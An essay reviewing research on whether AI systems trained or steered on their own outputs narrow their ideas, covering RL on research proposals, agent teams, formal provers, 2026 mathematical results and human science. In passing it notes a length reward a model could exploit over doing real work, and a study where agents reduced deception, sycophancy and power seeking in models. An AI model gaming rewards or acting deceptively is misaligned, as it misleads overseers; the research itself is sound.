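Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied two models that train on each other's output, each with its own filter and its own measure of success. When a model trains on its own output in isolation, adding more filtered data moves it toward what its filter rewards. In a simulated pair, adding more filtered data to the first model raised that model's score. It also raised the second model's score when the two influenced each other weakly, but lowered it when the influence was strong. The scores were average rewards, so they do not show whether the pair became more or less varied. If both models train on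 enough real data, the pair settles at a single stable point.

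## Experiments that trained or steered models on their own research results

If a filter gives crashed experiments a score of zero, a model should learn to propose ideas that are easy to run. Si and colleagues observed this when they trained Qwen3-30B with execution rewards, in an experiment close to a full retraining loop.

The researchers trained the model separately on two tasks. The first was the program for training a small language model, with 128 ideas per round. The second was a program that uses reinforcement learning to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems, with 256 ideas per round. An idea's score on the second task was the highest accuracy the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached on problems outside its training set.

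| Program to improve | Rounds | Average score at start | Average score at end | Score of unmodified program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40 | 0.253 | 0.343 | 0.480 |
| Language model | 68 | 0.194 | 0.246 | 0.307 |

The average score rose on both problems, but the best score in each round fluctuated without a clear upward trend. Even at the end, the average idea scored below the unmodified program.

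The gains could have come entirely from fewer failures. If every idea that ran had matched the unmodified program, the averages would be explained by a rise in the share of working ideas from 53% to 71% on the mathematics problem and from 63% to 80% on the other.

The ideas also became less varied. On the language-model problem, two themes grew from 51 of the 128 ideas at the start to 119 by round 68, while ideas on all other subjects fell from 77 to nine. The ratio of ideas on those two themes to all others therefore grew about twentyfold, an average of only 4.5% per round. This is consistent with the theory of filtering, in which slightly unequal pass rates compound.

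One of the two themes, averaging the small model's parameters over time, was useful. The best solution from the team's separate search combined it with several changes to the small model's architecture and settings. The trained model kept proposing averaging but nearly stopped proposing ideas that could have been combined with it.

### Why simple ideas won

During training, the reasoning that Qwen3-30B wrote before each idea became much shorter, while the ideas stayed about the same length. To find out why, Si and colleagues sorted the ideas from each of the first 20 rounds by the length of their reasoning. The 30% of ideas with the longest reasoning ran successfully less often than the 30% with the shortest.

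The team hypothesizes that longer reasoning leads to more complex ideas, which crash more often and score zero, so training favors short reasoning and simple proposals. The evidence is a correlation, since the team did not measure the complexity of the ideas directly.

Whether an idea's code runs also depends on which model writes it. For the mathematics problem, the code ran for 84% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas when Claude implemented them and 42% when GPT-5 did. For the language-model problem, the figures were 90% and 78%. Better coding models should therefore reduce the penalty on complex ideas.

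Preventing crashes would not remove the whole bias, because ambitious ideas that run can still perform badly. In their separate search, Si and colleagues divided the ideas into those that only changed existing settings and those that needed new algorithms. The table shows the small language model's loss for each kind (lower is better). A crashed run produces no loss value, so the table includes only ideas that ran.

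| Model proposing ideas | Settings, average | Settings, best | New algorithms, average | New algorithms, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.254 | 3.195 | 3.894 | 3.170 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 3.251 | 3.208 | 3.679 | 3.208 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 3.329 | 3.147 | 3.419 | 3.141 |

New algorithms did worse on average for all three models, but they produced the best result for two of them and tied for the third. Training that raises the average would therefore favor changes to settings and move models away from the kind of idea that produced most of the best results. However, new algorithms made up 69% to 91% of the ideas, which gave them more chances to produce the best one.

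### Three attempted fixes

Si and colleagues tried three ways to keep the model exploring, all on the mathematics problem. They stopped each one early because they saw no clear gain.

The researchers first added a random selection of ideas and results from the previous round to the prompt, but scores in the early rounds did not improve significantly.

Next, they added a reward for longer output, capped at 0.3. The reasoning stopped getting shorter, but the total reward did not rise. The cap may have been too high, since it exceeded the average accuracy of 0.253 at the start of the main experiment. A model could get more reward for writing at length than for proposing a typical idea.

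Their last attempt penalized ideas for resembling those of the previous round. They measured resemblance by Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Similarity stayed level during training, and accuracy rose about as much as it had without the penalty, at least in the early rounds. But a model can lower its word overlap by describing the same method in new terms, and the run was too short to show whether the extra variety would eventually have improved the best idea.

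### Searching without retraining

The same team also ran an evolutionary search, which puts earlier ideas and their scores in the prompt instead of changing the model's parameters. They used Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and ran about ten rounds, with 50 ideas per round for the mathematics problem and 80 per round for the language-model problem.

Unlike reinforcement learning, the search improved the best result. On the mathematics problem, it raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford course that set the same task. On the language-model problem, it cut the time needed to reach a fixed loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, although human enthusiasts had cut it to 2.1 minutes. The search used about 800 ideas, compared with roughly 8,700 for reinforcement learning.

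The comparison does not isolate the effect of retraining, because the search used much stronger models. Si and colleagues report no search with Qwen3-30B and no reinforcement learning on the Claude models or GPT-5. In the search, they also asked the models for some ideas unlike the earlier ones, while in the main reinforcement learning prompt they asked only for improvements.

Feedback did help when the model wasn't trained on it. With GPT-5 on the language-model problem, the search clearly did better than generating the same number of ideas without showing the model any results.

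However, Sonnet and GPT-5 leveled off early, and only Opus kept finding better solutions as the search went on. On the mathematics problem, Sonnet found that a simpler training rule worked better than the standard one. It used that rule in every later round and adjusted the settings around it, but its best result, 69.4%, came in round two.

Sonnet's concentration still led to the better result on the mathematics problem, where Opus continued to improve but reached only 61.6%. On the language-model problem, Opus did better than Sonnet and found the best solution by combining many changes. Leveling off early also does not prove that a model's ideas have lost variety, because a model can try many different ideas without finding a better one. GPT-5 leveled off on the mathematics problem even though 95% of its ideas involved new algorithms.

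### Nine agents with a shared forum

Agents that share their findings can narrow their search without any retraining. Wen and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. They measured progress by the share of the performance gap the agents closed, where 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weaker model and 1 meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct labels. Each agent had its own workspace and could read the other agents' findings and code.

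The researchers compared two teams of nine agents. Each agent on the first team started with a different, loosely described research direction, while those on the second received no separate directions. At each step, Claude assigned every agent's idea to one of eleven method families, such as self-training, distillation or data filtering, and the researchers calculated the entropy of those labels across the team.

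Without assigned directions, entropy fell quickly as the agents converged on a few families of methods, especially self-training. Assigning directions largely prevented this. The directed team also progressed faster and finished with a higher score than the undirected team. Directed agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, compared with 0.23 for two of the researchers, who had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods.

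This experiment trained only the small models that the research agents experimented on, not the agents themselves. The narrowing must therefore have come from tendencies the agents already shared, from what they read in the forum, or from both.

The evidence for assigned directions comes from one team of each kind and one dataset. Wen and colleagues estimated their uncertainty by resampling individual agents, but agents who read one another's work are not independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The assigned directions also served as advice about what might be worth trying, so some of the benefit may have come from that advice rather than from the variety.

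Loose directions worked better than detailed ones in the team's preliminary tests. When Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the pool leaned heavily toward self-training, and extra rounds of sampling and debate only partly corrected this. Many of the ideas sounded convincing but failed, and agents committed to them wasted computing time they could have used on other ideas.

Several of the less popular directions produced good results. The researchers describe five methods from the experiment, ranging from reweighting the training data to correcting the weak labels statistically. These methods scored between 0.62 and 0.93, well above the human-tuned score of 0.23. The researchers had expected many of the agents' successful directions to fail. When they tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks, one worked on both mathematics and coding and the other only on mathematics.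 A team with a single method would have had no substitute if that method failed to transfer.

Wen and colleagues also point out that a search guided only by scores may abandon a whole research direction when an experiment fails because its training became unstable. An agent that reads the training logs can correct the settings and run the idea again. Si and colleagues' reinforcement learning had no such step after a failed run.

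### Directions from human researchers

A later Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), found no benefit from human directions. It tested teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents on reducing ten unwanted behaviors in language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes and posted the result to a shared forum and leaderboard.

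The researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research. They started 30 runs, each from one of these ideas, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets performed about equally well. In a further test, giving each of the five agents a different human direction did not help either.

This result contradicts the earlier one less directly than it seems to. Wen and colleagues assigned loose directions, whereas the August runs began with one specific idea that the agents had to implement faithfully before changing it. Every August run also started with a survey of published methods, so agents without a human direction could still draw on human ideas. Chen and colleagues therefore say that their comparison tests who should choose the direction, not whether human ideas are useful.

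The agents often proposed the same kind of method for a given problem. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a technique published in 2023. For power seeking, 95% used preference training. Chen and colleagues attribute this convergence to the dominant literature on each problem.

Agents could still innovate within a popular approach or leave it. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, agents improved the standard sycophancy method by adjusting the model's internal activity while it wrote its training examples. On two other problems, agents switched from plain fine-tuning to preference training once it gave better results. A model whose training had nearly eliminated the alternative might not have switched.

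Chen and colleagues conclude that how broadly the agents explored did not correlate with their performance, because the entropy of method families stayed roughly flat, with a slight decline, while scores improved. But scores tend to improve as a search makes more attempts, whatever happens to its variety. The team recognized the same problem when they measured complexity. More complex methods seemed to score higher, but mainly because they came later, and the relationship weakened or reversed among methods from the same stage of a run. A fair test of variety would likewise compare broad and narrow searches after the same number of attempts.

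In a more direct test, additional runs on sycophancy and power seeking let agents use a method only if a language model judged it sufficiently novel. The winning method's model-rated novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human researchers' ideas scored 36 and 41, no higher than the agents' usual proposals.

The unusual methods matched or beat the usual ones on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. In separate conversations designed to provoke the unwanted behavior, the unusual method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. The agents had therefore been neglecting at least one worthwhile approach, and changing their instructions was enough to get them to try it. With so few runs, it is hard to say how often this would happen.

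### Taste and diversity

What scientists call research taste includes choosing a promising direction before seeing any results. In suggesting that research may need only diversity, Wen and colleagues judge taste solely by whether the chosen directions work.

Their suggestion is most plausible when experiments need few resources and can be scored reliably, because a team can then try many directions and keep the best. It is less helpful when an experiment takes months or nobody has agreed on how to measure success. In both Anthropic studies, people had already chosen the problem and how to score the results.

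Models may also share a taste in research, which would make a team of them less diverse than its size suggests. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave eight models the goal and results of a recent machine-learning project and two possible next steps. The project's authors had recommended one, and the other came from a similar paper. Trehan and Chopra asked each question twice, swapping the order of the options, so that a preference for whichever came first would not count as a real choice.

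Depending on the model, the models chose the authors' option in both orders on 45.0% to 67.5% of the 80 questions, and the alternative in both orders on 15.0% to 36.2%. On 24 questions, at least four of the eight models chose the alternative in both orders. If the models had differed from the authors independently, and at the same overall rate on every question, this would have happened on about 11.

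The models therefore tended to disagree with the authors on the same questions. Some of the alternatives may have been better, so the models were not necessarily making the same mistakes.

### A community of 936 agents

Larger groups of agents can be used to test whether research builds on itself when ideas are passed on through papers rather than training. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint by Samuel Schmidgall, Rehaan Ahmad and 41 co-authors, describes 936 agents that wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, dates the preprint to November 19. People at 35 real laboratories supplied the computers, budgets and topics, and the agents did the research and shared it on a common server.

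In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), two Gemini models rated studies by AI agents against 202 human preprints on similar subjects without knowing who had written them. The agents' studies scored 2.01 points higher for experimental rigor on a ten-point scale and only 0.39 points lower for novelty. These results are more mixed than the summary in Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026), which described more rigorous research with far fewer novel concepts.

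A second comparison, in continual learning (the study of how models can learn new skills without losing old ones), found a much larger gap. Of 166 human papers accepted at major conferences, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting. Only 20% of the agents' 125 studies did. Among the human papers, 76% proposed a fix and beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11% of the agents' studies.

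The comparison with conference papers favors the human researchers because reviewers select papers partly for novelty, and the agents' studies passed no similar filter. The preprint comparison is fairer in that respect, but its novelty scores come from models that read only the text. In the same project, all 21 arrangements of text-only judges failed a basic test that used scrambled writing. The agents also received equal credit for negative results, which gave them less reason to invent a method that worked.

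There was little sign that the agents' research accumulated. Maier reports that chains of citations, in which one paper cites a second, the second cites a third, and so on, were no longer than random citation would produce. However, twelve weeks is a short time for a literature to develop, and a citation does not show whether one study depended on another.

In controlled trials within the project, showing agents one another's scores made them crowd around an early leader instead of exploring. This is closer to a causal result than the fall in entropy among Wen and colleagues' agents, because the trials changed what the agents could see. It also suggests that a shared leaderboard can reduce diversity as a filter does, even though agents remain free to try other directions.

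Sharing can still improve results. Schmidgall and Moor (2025) built *AgentRxiv*, an archive where automated laboratories could deposit and retrieve reports, and found that agents with access to earlier work improved more than isolated ones. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from their system, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on sycophancy, compared with 23.3% with the forum. Each version was run only once.

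Agents that share a literature can also make new discoveries, at least in mathematics, where they can check a construction exactly. Wesley (2026), in *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment*, describes agents from several model families that chose their own directions and built up a shared collection of papers. They obtained new results on five problems, including new arrangements of 604 equal spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. The agents also wrote theorems that explained how their constructions worked.

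### Changing the model or changing what it sees

These experiments show that agents can narrow their research without being retrained. Agents with fixed parameters converged on self-training, on a popular sycophancy method, or on an approach that led early. They explored more widely when given different instructions or less information about scores, so the underlying model could still produce much of the variety.

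The narrowing in Si and colleagues' reinforcement learning was different because the prompt in the main experiment never changed. With the same prompt, the model produced 77 ideas outside the two favored themes at the start and only nine at the end, so the narrowing must have come from changes in the model's parameters. The team did not report whether a different prompt could have restored the missing ideas. When they tried varying the prompt during training, they mainly measured whether scores improved.

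Neither Si and colleagues nor the two Anthropic teams fine-tuned a model on its own accepted research ideas over several rounds. Si and colleagues' experiment partly indicates what such fine-tuning would do, since their method also makes successful ideas more probable. But fine-tuning might preserve more variety, because it does not directly penalize low-scoring ideas. It might also concentrate faster on harmless tweaks if the filter accepts every idea that runs.

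The experiment could overstate how much ideas would narrow in a real research program. Each model worked on a single problem for dozens of rounds, so it could settle on one answer without having to remain useful on other problems. A model trained on hundreds of problems might keep pursuing more directions because different problems reward different ones.

The model also started from the same program in every round. Averaging the parameters therefore earned the same reward in round 68 as in round 1, whereas a research team would have adopted the idea once and then tried others. Adding accepted ideas to the program would remove the reward for repeating them, but that may not be enough to keep a search varied. He and colleagues saw narrowing even in a loop that built on its accepted edits.

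## Whether a perfect proof checker prevents narrowing

Formal mathematics allows a cleaner test of filtering than experiments on training programs. A proof checker such as Lean accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones, so it adds no noise and has no bias against unusual methods. In theory, an exact filter leaves the balance among valid proofs unchanged. If a model still loses variety when it trains on its own checked proofs, something else in the loop must be responsible.

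### Training a prover on its own proofs

A prover is a language model that writes proofs in a formal language. Developers often train it by expert iteration, as Polu and colleagues did. The model attempts many theorems, learns from the proofs that pass the checker and tries again. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) used more than 20,000 days of processor time to run this cycle on Lean Workbook, a collection of about 140,000 statements that software translated from ordinary mathematics problems.

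A training set can be lopsided even if every proof in it is correct. Suppose a model makes 32 attempts at each of two theorems, and an attempt succeeds 90% of the time on the first and 2% of the time on the second. On average, the first theorem supplies about 29 proofs and the second 0.6. About half the time, the second supplies none. If the model proves easy theorems by rearranging algebra and hard ones by some less familiar method, almost all its new training data will be algebra, because most of the accepted proofs come from theorems it can already handle.

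Developers can reduce this imbalance by keeping only a few proofs of each theorem, but they can't train on proofs the model never found. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) reports that expert iteration quickly stops improving a prover because correct proofs become too scarce.

### What pass@k measures

Accuracy on a single attempt can hide a loss of variety. Researchers therefore also use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

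pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A benchmark's score is the average over its problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 is closer to the share of problems the model can solve at all.

The table shows how the two can move in opposite directions. The model attempts ten easy theorems and ten hard ones, and training makes it better at the easy ones and worse at the hard ones.

| | Before training | After training |
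|---|---|---|
| Success rate on each easy theorem | 50% | 90% |
| Success rate on each hard theorem | 2% | 0.1% |
| Pass@1 | 26% | 45% |
| Pass@256 | 99.7% | 61% |

The model improves a lot when measured only by pass@1, but the methods that worked on the hard theorems have become so rare that 256 attempts usually fail to produce one.

Pass@k measures how many problems a model solves. It does not measure how many ways the model can solve each one. A prover with a single reliable proof of every theorem would score 100% at any k. So a rise in pass@k at large k does not show that a model has kept several methods for each problem, though a fall is good evidence that it has lost useful methods.

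### Reasoning models before and after reinforcement learning

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the problems covered mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem on the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems before training than after. In another run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

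Yue and colleagues found that, on a set of competition problems, the original model could solve almost every problem the trained model could. The original model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. They conclude that the training made existing solutions more frequent and did not add new ones.

Lucky guesses could explain part of this result, because a model with hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by faulty reasoning. The researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On one school mathematics benchmark, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The programming results followed the same pattern, and guessing is unlikely to explain them because a guessed program almost never passes every test.

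More predictable output explains only part of the loss. When the team raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the original model's, the trained model still solved fewer problems than the original at large k.

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would reverse the result. Generating 32 attempts per problem during training instead of eight helped slightly, but the original model still scored higher at large k.

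Changing the training method can produce real gains. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses repeated sampling to find problems at or beyond the edge of a model's ability. A teacher then provides guidance on those problems, and reinforcement learning consolidates what the model learned. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families.

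However, the teacher's guidance is outside data, so this result does not show that a closed loop can widen its own range of methods. Yue and colleagues had found something similar with a small model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The small model clearly beat its own base model at every k they tried. Both results suggest that a model can learn new methods if they come from an outside source.

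### A reward for unlikely proofs

Changing the reward can also help, and it needs no teacher. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, trained a DeepSeek prover on 9,600 theorems that earlier searches had shown to be provable. They used GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with 32 attempts at each theorem. The trained prover did much better than the original with up to 16 attempts per theorem, but worse with several hundred.

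GRPO weights each attempt at a theorem by its reward minus the average reward for all attempts at that theorem, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. A lone success among 32 attempts gets a weight of about 5.6, while each success gets a weight of 1 if half the attempts succeed. Theorems that the model always or never proves have no effect. The algorithm therefore corrects some of the imbalance between easy and hard theorems that affects expert iteration.

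He, Fried and Welleck ranked the correct proofs of each theorem by their probability under the original model. Training usually raised the probability of the most probable proofs and almost never raised that of the least probable, an effect the researchers call rank bias. GRPO's objective gives every correct proof of a theorem the same weight, so they suspect that the cause is the optimizer, the procedure that turns the objective into changes in the model's parameters.

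The effect of neglecting rare proofs depends on the number of attempts. Suppose training makes success on a theorem 20% more likely. If the success rate was 50%, it rises to 60%, which adds ten percentage points to pass@1 and practically nothing to pass@512. If the rate was 1 in 512, the same increase adds only 0.04 points to pass@1 but raises pass@512 from 63% to 70%. Improving results over many attempts therefore requires making rare proofs more common.

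The team's remedy pays slightly less for proofs that the model was already likely to write. With 32 attempts, a correct proof earns

r = 1 − 0.25 × (32 − rank) / 32,

where the most probable attempt has rank 0 and the least probable has rank 31. A correct proof therefore earns between 0.75 and 0.99, and an incorrect one still earns zero. The researchers skipped theorems on which all the attempts had succeeded or all had failed, so that rarity alone never drove the training.

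They also tried making two updates on each batch instead of one. The first update tends to push the probable proofs to a built-in limit, so the second acts on the rarer ones. The table shows how many of the 9,600 theorems each version proved at least once during training.

| Training method | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7,707 |
| Standard GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two updates per batch | 8,008 |
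| Reward for unlikely proofs | 8,023 |
| Both changes | 8,065 |

The last three versions also had a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model. In a separate run, that penalty alone stopped the decline at large numbers of attempts but brought little improvement over the original.

With both changes, the number of different proofs the model wrote per training step fell at first and then rose, while it kept falling under the other versions. This count may overstate the variety of methods, since two proofs can differ in their text but follow the same argument. The reward for unlikely proofs slightly reduced performance when the model had only one or two attempts.

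In a larger run on 11,000 theorems, the team's prover solved 88.8% of a held-out set within 128 attempts, compared with 83.1% for the original model. DeepSeek's version, also trained with GRPO, reached 87.5%. Standard GRPO therefore does not always lower the solve rate at 128 attempts. The new reward's advantage over DeepSeek's version was barely larger than the measurement error.

These experiments show that a perfect checker does not prevent narrowing with at least one common training method. The checker made no errors, and the model still neglected its rarer valid proofs. The proofs were short, though, and He, Fried and Welleck caution that models that reason at length before answering may behave differently.

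### Provers that write their own problems

A prover eventually stops learning from a fixed list of theorems. Dong and Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover avoids this by using one model in two roles. The conjecturer proposes new statements, often variants of known ones, and the prover tries to prove them. The conjecturer is meant to propose statements that the current prover can only just prove.

This target excludes trivial statements, because the prover succeeds on them almost every time. It also excludes statements that are false or far too hard. As the prover improves, conjectures that used to be suitable become too easy, and the conjecturer has to propose harder ones.

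The results were much better than those of expert iteration. Dong and Ma report that their system proved 28.5% of the statements in Lean Workbook, or roughly 40,000 theorems, compared with a previous best of 13.1%, or 18,000. The system generated 51.3 billion tokens during training. On a harder benchmark based on the Putnam competition for university students, the final model proved only eight of 644 problems, even with 3,200 attempts at each.

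Aiming for the right difficulty does not guarantee variety, because a conjecturer could meet the target with endless versions of one inequality. According to *LeanConjecturer* (2025), a weakness of the Self-play Theorem Prover is that its conjectures tend to cluster on particular topics even when the starting statements are diverse. The doubling in proved theorems shows that such conjectures can still be useful for training, but not how much a more varied set would have added.

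*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) treats theorems as points in a network and links two of them if every prover of a given kind would prove them at nearly the same rate. If the allowed difference is 10 percentage points, a theorem that a prover proves half the time is linked only to theorems it proves 40% to 60% of the time. In self-play, a conjecturer that follows these links can lead an improving prover to much harder theorems in small steps. But it will miss any theorem not connected to its starting points by a chain of links, and it may follow the same few chains repeatedly.

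Some systems generate conjectures without retraining. The system in *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) puts theorems it has already proved into the prompt, so new conjectures and proofs can build on them. It rediscovered a research-level theorem.

A proof checker cannot assess whether a conjecture is worth proving. Lean would accept a million theorems of the form 2 + 3 = 5. A statement's difficulty for the current prover is only a rough measure of how interesting it is, since many hard statements are dull. Even strong models had trouble finding worthwhile conjectures in the summer of 2026. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that the company's Astra model was not building new branches of mathematics or "posing interesting new conjectures", despite its success with existing ones.

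### The mathematical results of 2026

In 2026, models trained on checked proofs solved many famous problems that familiar methods had failed to solve. If this training had confined the models to those methods, they should have struggled with these problems.

On October 6, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the unique games conjecture. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026), the conjecture is roughly that, for a problem about satisfying many constraints at once, even a poor approximate solution can be extremely hard to find. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for years. She wrote that the proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code", meaning a way of encoding solutions so that random checks reveal errors. She had expected a proof to use a more natural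 code and still thinks that such a proof may exist.

Other results in the release also departed from established approaches. One was a faster algorithm for multiplying matrices, which Aaronson says works in a completely different way from its predecessors. Another settled a question about quantum computers the opposite way from what most specialists expected. The release also contained proofs of the unique games conjecture's main consequences that do not rely on the conjecture, so the AI had found two ways to prove some of the same results.

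In August, Gowers (2026) observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that almost all the most famous AI results were counterexamples to conjectures, although models could also find difficult proofs. He expected his account to become outdated quickly, and the pattern did not last. Two months later, the unique games proof confirmed a major conjecture.

One of those counterexamples shows how a model can broaden research that people have narrowed, by searching in a direction they have neglected. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs in a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reported that the tools were not new, though their use on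 this problem appeared to be. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood told the magazine that people had probably made less progress because they believed the conjecture was true.

The search for elliptic curves of high rank went differently. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank measures how many independent families of solutions in fractions it has. The highest known rank was 29 until August 2026, when searches that used AI found curves of rank at least 30, 31 and later 32. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, all the new curves came from a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, which slices a particular geometric surface to produce high-rank curves. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist, estimates that he and others have examined about 10¹⁹ curves, of which three have a rank of at least 32.

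This search concentrated on one direction, and it worked. When a method keeps producing records and checking a curve takes little work, there is good reason to reuse it. The method has not helped with the larger question of whether ranks have an upper limit, which the mathematician Blair Butler thinks will need a new idea. The search was also not completely uniform, since Li began finding other productive surfaces in August. Neither the old technique nor the choice of problem came from a retraining loop, so the curves are weak evidence that such a loop caused the concentration.

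The successes are also limited evidence about diversity, even where they are strong evidence of novelty. One brilliant proof shows that a model can reach an unusual idea at least once, but not how many other approaches the model tried or whether an earlier version would have tried more. A company that makes thousands of attempts at a problem may find a rare construction even after training has made such constructions rarer. Testing for narrowing would require samples of attempts at the same problems, including the failures, from successive versions of a model.

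People also supplied much of the variety by posing the problems. The Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge proved with Anthropic's models in November, dates from 1859 (Aaronson, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Later that month, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of another long-standing conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on the same day. It says that the permanent of a matrix is much harder to compute than the similar-looking determinant. Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) notes that the two proofs give different lower bounds on the size of the calculation, so they are not the same argument throughout. But both companies' systems were working from a list of questions that mathematicians had built up over decades.

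These results rule out the strongest version of the concern, that models trained this way can only repeat familiar methods. They are compatible with a weaker version, that unusual methods remain possible but appear in a shrinking share of attempts. Two studies, by Yue and colleagues and by He, Fried and Welleck, measured that share more directly, on much smaller models.

### From proofs to noisy experiments

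Better filters alone are unlikely to prevent narrowing in automated research, since rare proofs became rarer even with a perfect filter. Rank bias arises after filtering, so a loop that trains on experimental scores with the same algorithm could also have it.

Giving a bonus for rarity is harder to justify when ideas are tested by experiment. A rare proof that passes Lean is valid, so rewarding it more is safe, but a rare idea that passes an experiment may just have been lucky. Suppose that 20% of familiar ideas and 1% of unusual ones are real improvements, that real improvements always pass, and that 5% of the rest pass because of noise. Then 83% of the familiar ideas that pass are real improvements, compared with only 17% of the unusual ones, so a bonus for rarity would mostly reward luck. Requiring ideas to pass a second run of the experiment, with independent noise, would raise the figure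 for unusual ideas to 80%.

Noise also undermines pass@k. With the same 5% error rate, a model that proposed 64 worthless ideas would have a 96% chance of at least one apparent success. Researchers would have to confirm the successes before counting them. They would also need enough computing power for hundreds of attempts, which is much harder to find when each attempt requires training a model than when it is a short proof.

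Provers also have the advantage of working on thousands of separate theorems. A proof of one rarely proves another, which puts some pressure on provers to keep different methods. A research loop that improves a single program, like Si and colleagues', lacks that pressure and could narrow faster than the provers did.

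## How human research fields lose and keep their variety

Human researchers also learn from their own field's accepted work. Reviewers decide which papers are published, later researchers read and cite those papers, and students learn about the most successful ones from textbooks. This resembles a retraining loop with peer review as the filter, except that each round takes years and involves thousands of people.

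Fields can neglect a direction for decades and still return to it. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) note in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* that neural networks, the basis of today's language models, were long a minority interest that most AI researchers had given up on. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, date many of the key concepts to the 1950s and 1980s. Researchers could apply them at scale only in the 2010s, once they had enough data and the graphics processors that companies had developed for video games.

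This history supports the argument's fifth premise, that some lost directions would have been worth exploring. In the 1990s, a filter that accurately scored neural networks on their results could still have eliminated a direction that later succeeded.

### Exploration and exploitation

In 1991 the organizational theorist James March described the choice behind such cases as one between exploration and exploitation. Exploitation means improving what already works, while exploration means trying things whose value nobody knows yet. March argued that organizations that learn from their results tend to exploit too much, because exploitation usually brings benefits sooner and more reliably.

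March illustrated this with a simulation that resembles a retraining loop. An organization keeps a set of shared beliefs, which March called its code. The members gradually adopt the code's beliefs, and the code is updated with the beliefs of members whose views are more accurate than the code. Organizations ended up with more accurate beliefs when their members learned slowly, because fast learners conformed before what they knew could enter the code. Replacing some members with newcomers also helped. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but more of what they knew was missing from the code.

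A retraining loop lacks this separation between members and code. The same parameters store what the system has learned and generate its new ideas, so each update changes the code and all the members at once.

### Rewards that spread researchers out

If all scientists see the same evidence and choose the most promising approach, they will all choose the same one. Suppose 20 scientists can pick between two approaches to a problem, at most one of which can work. The first has a 60% chance of being right and the second 20%. If everyone picks the first, the community has a 60% chance of success. If a few people are enough to make the right approach succeed, moving a few to the second raises that chance to 80%.

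The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that the desire for credit can produce such a split. If everyone who worked on the successful approach is equally likely to get the credit, each scientist's chance of getting it is the approach's probability of success divided by the number of people working on it. With 15 scientists on the first approach and five on the second, everyone's chance is 4%, and nobody gains by switching. *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), a university lecture, summarizes Kitcher as concluding that fame-seeking scientists may produce better science than those who care only about truth.

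Michael Strevens made a related argument in 2003 about the priority rule, which gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to the first person to make it. Making the same discovery again adds little for society and, under this rule, earns little credit. Scientists therefore have a reason to avoid problems they expect others to solve first.

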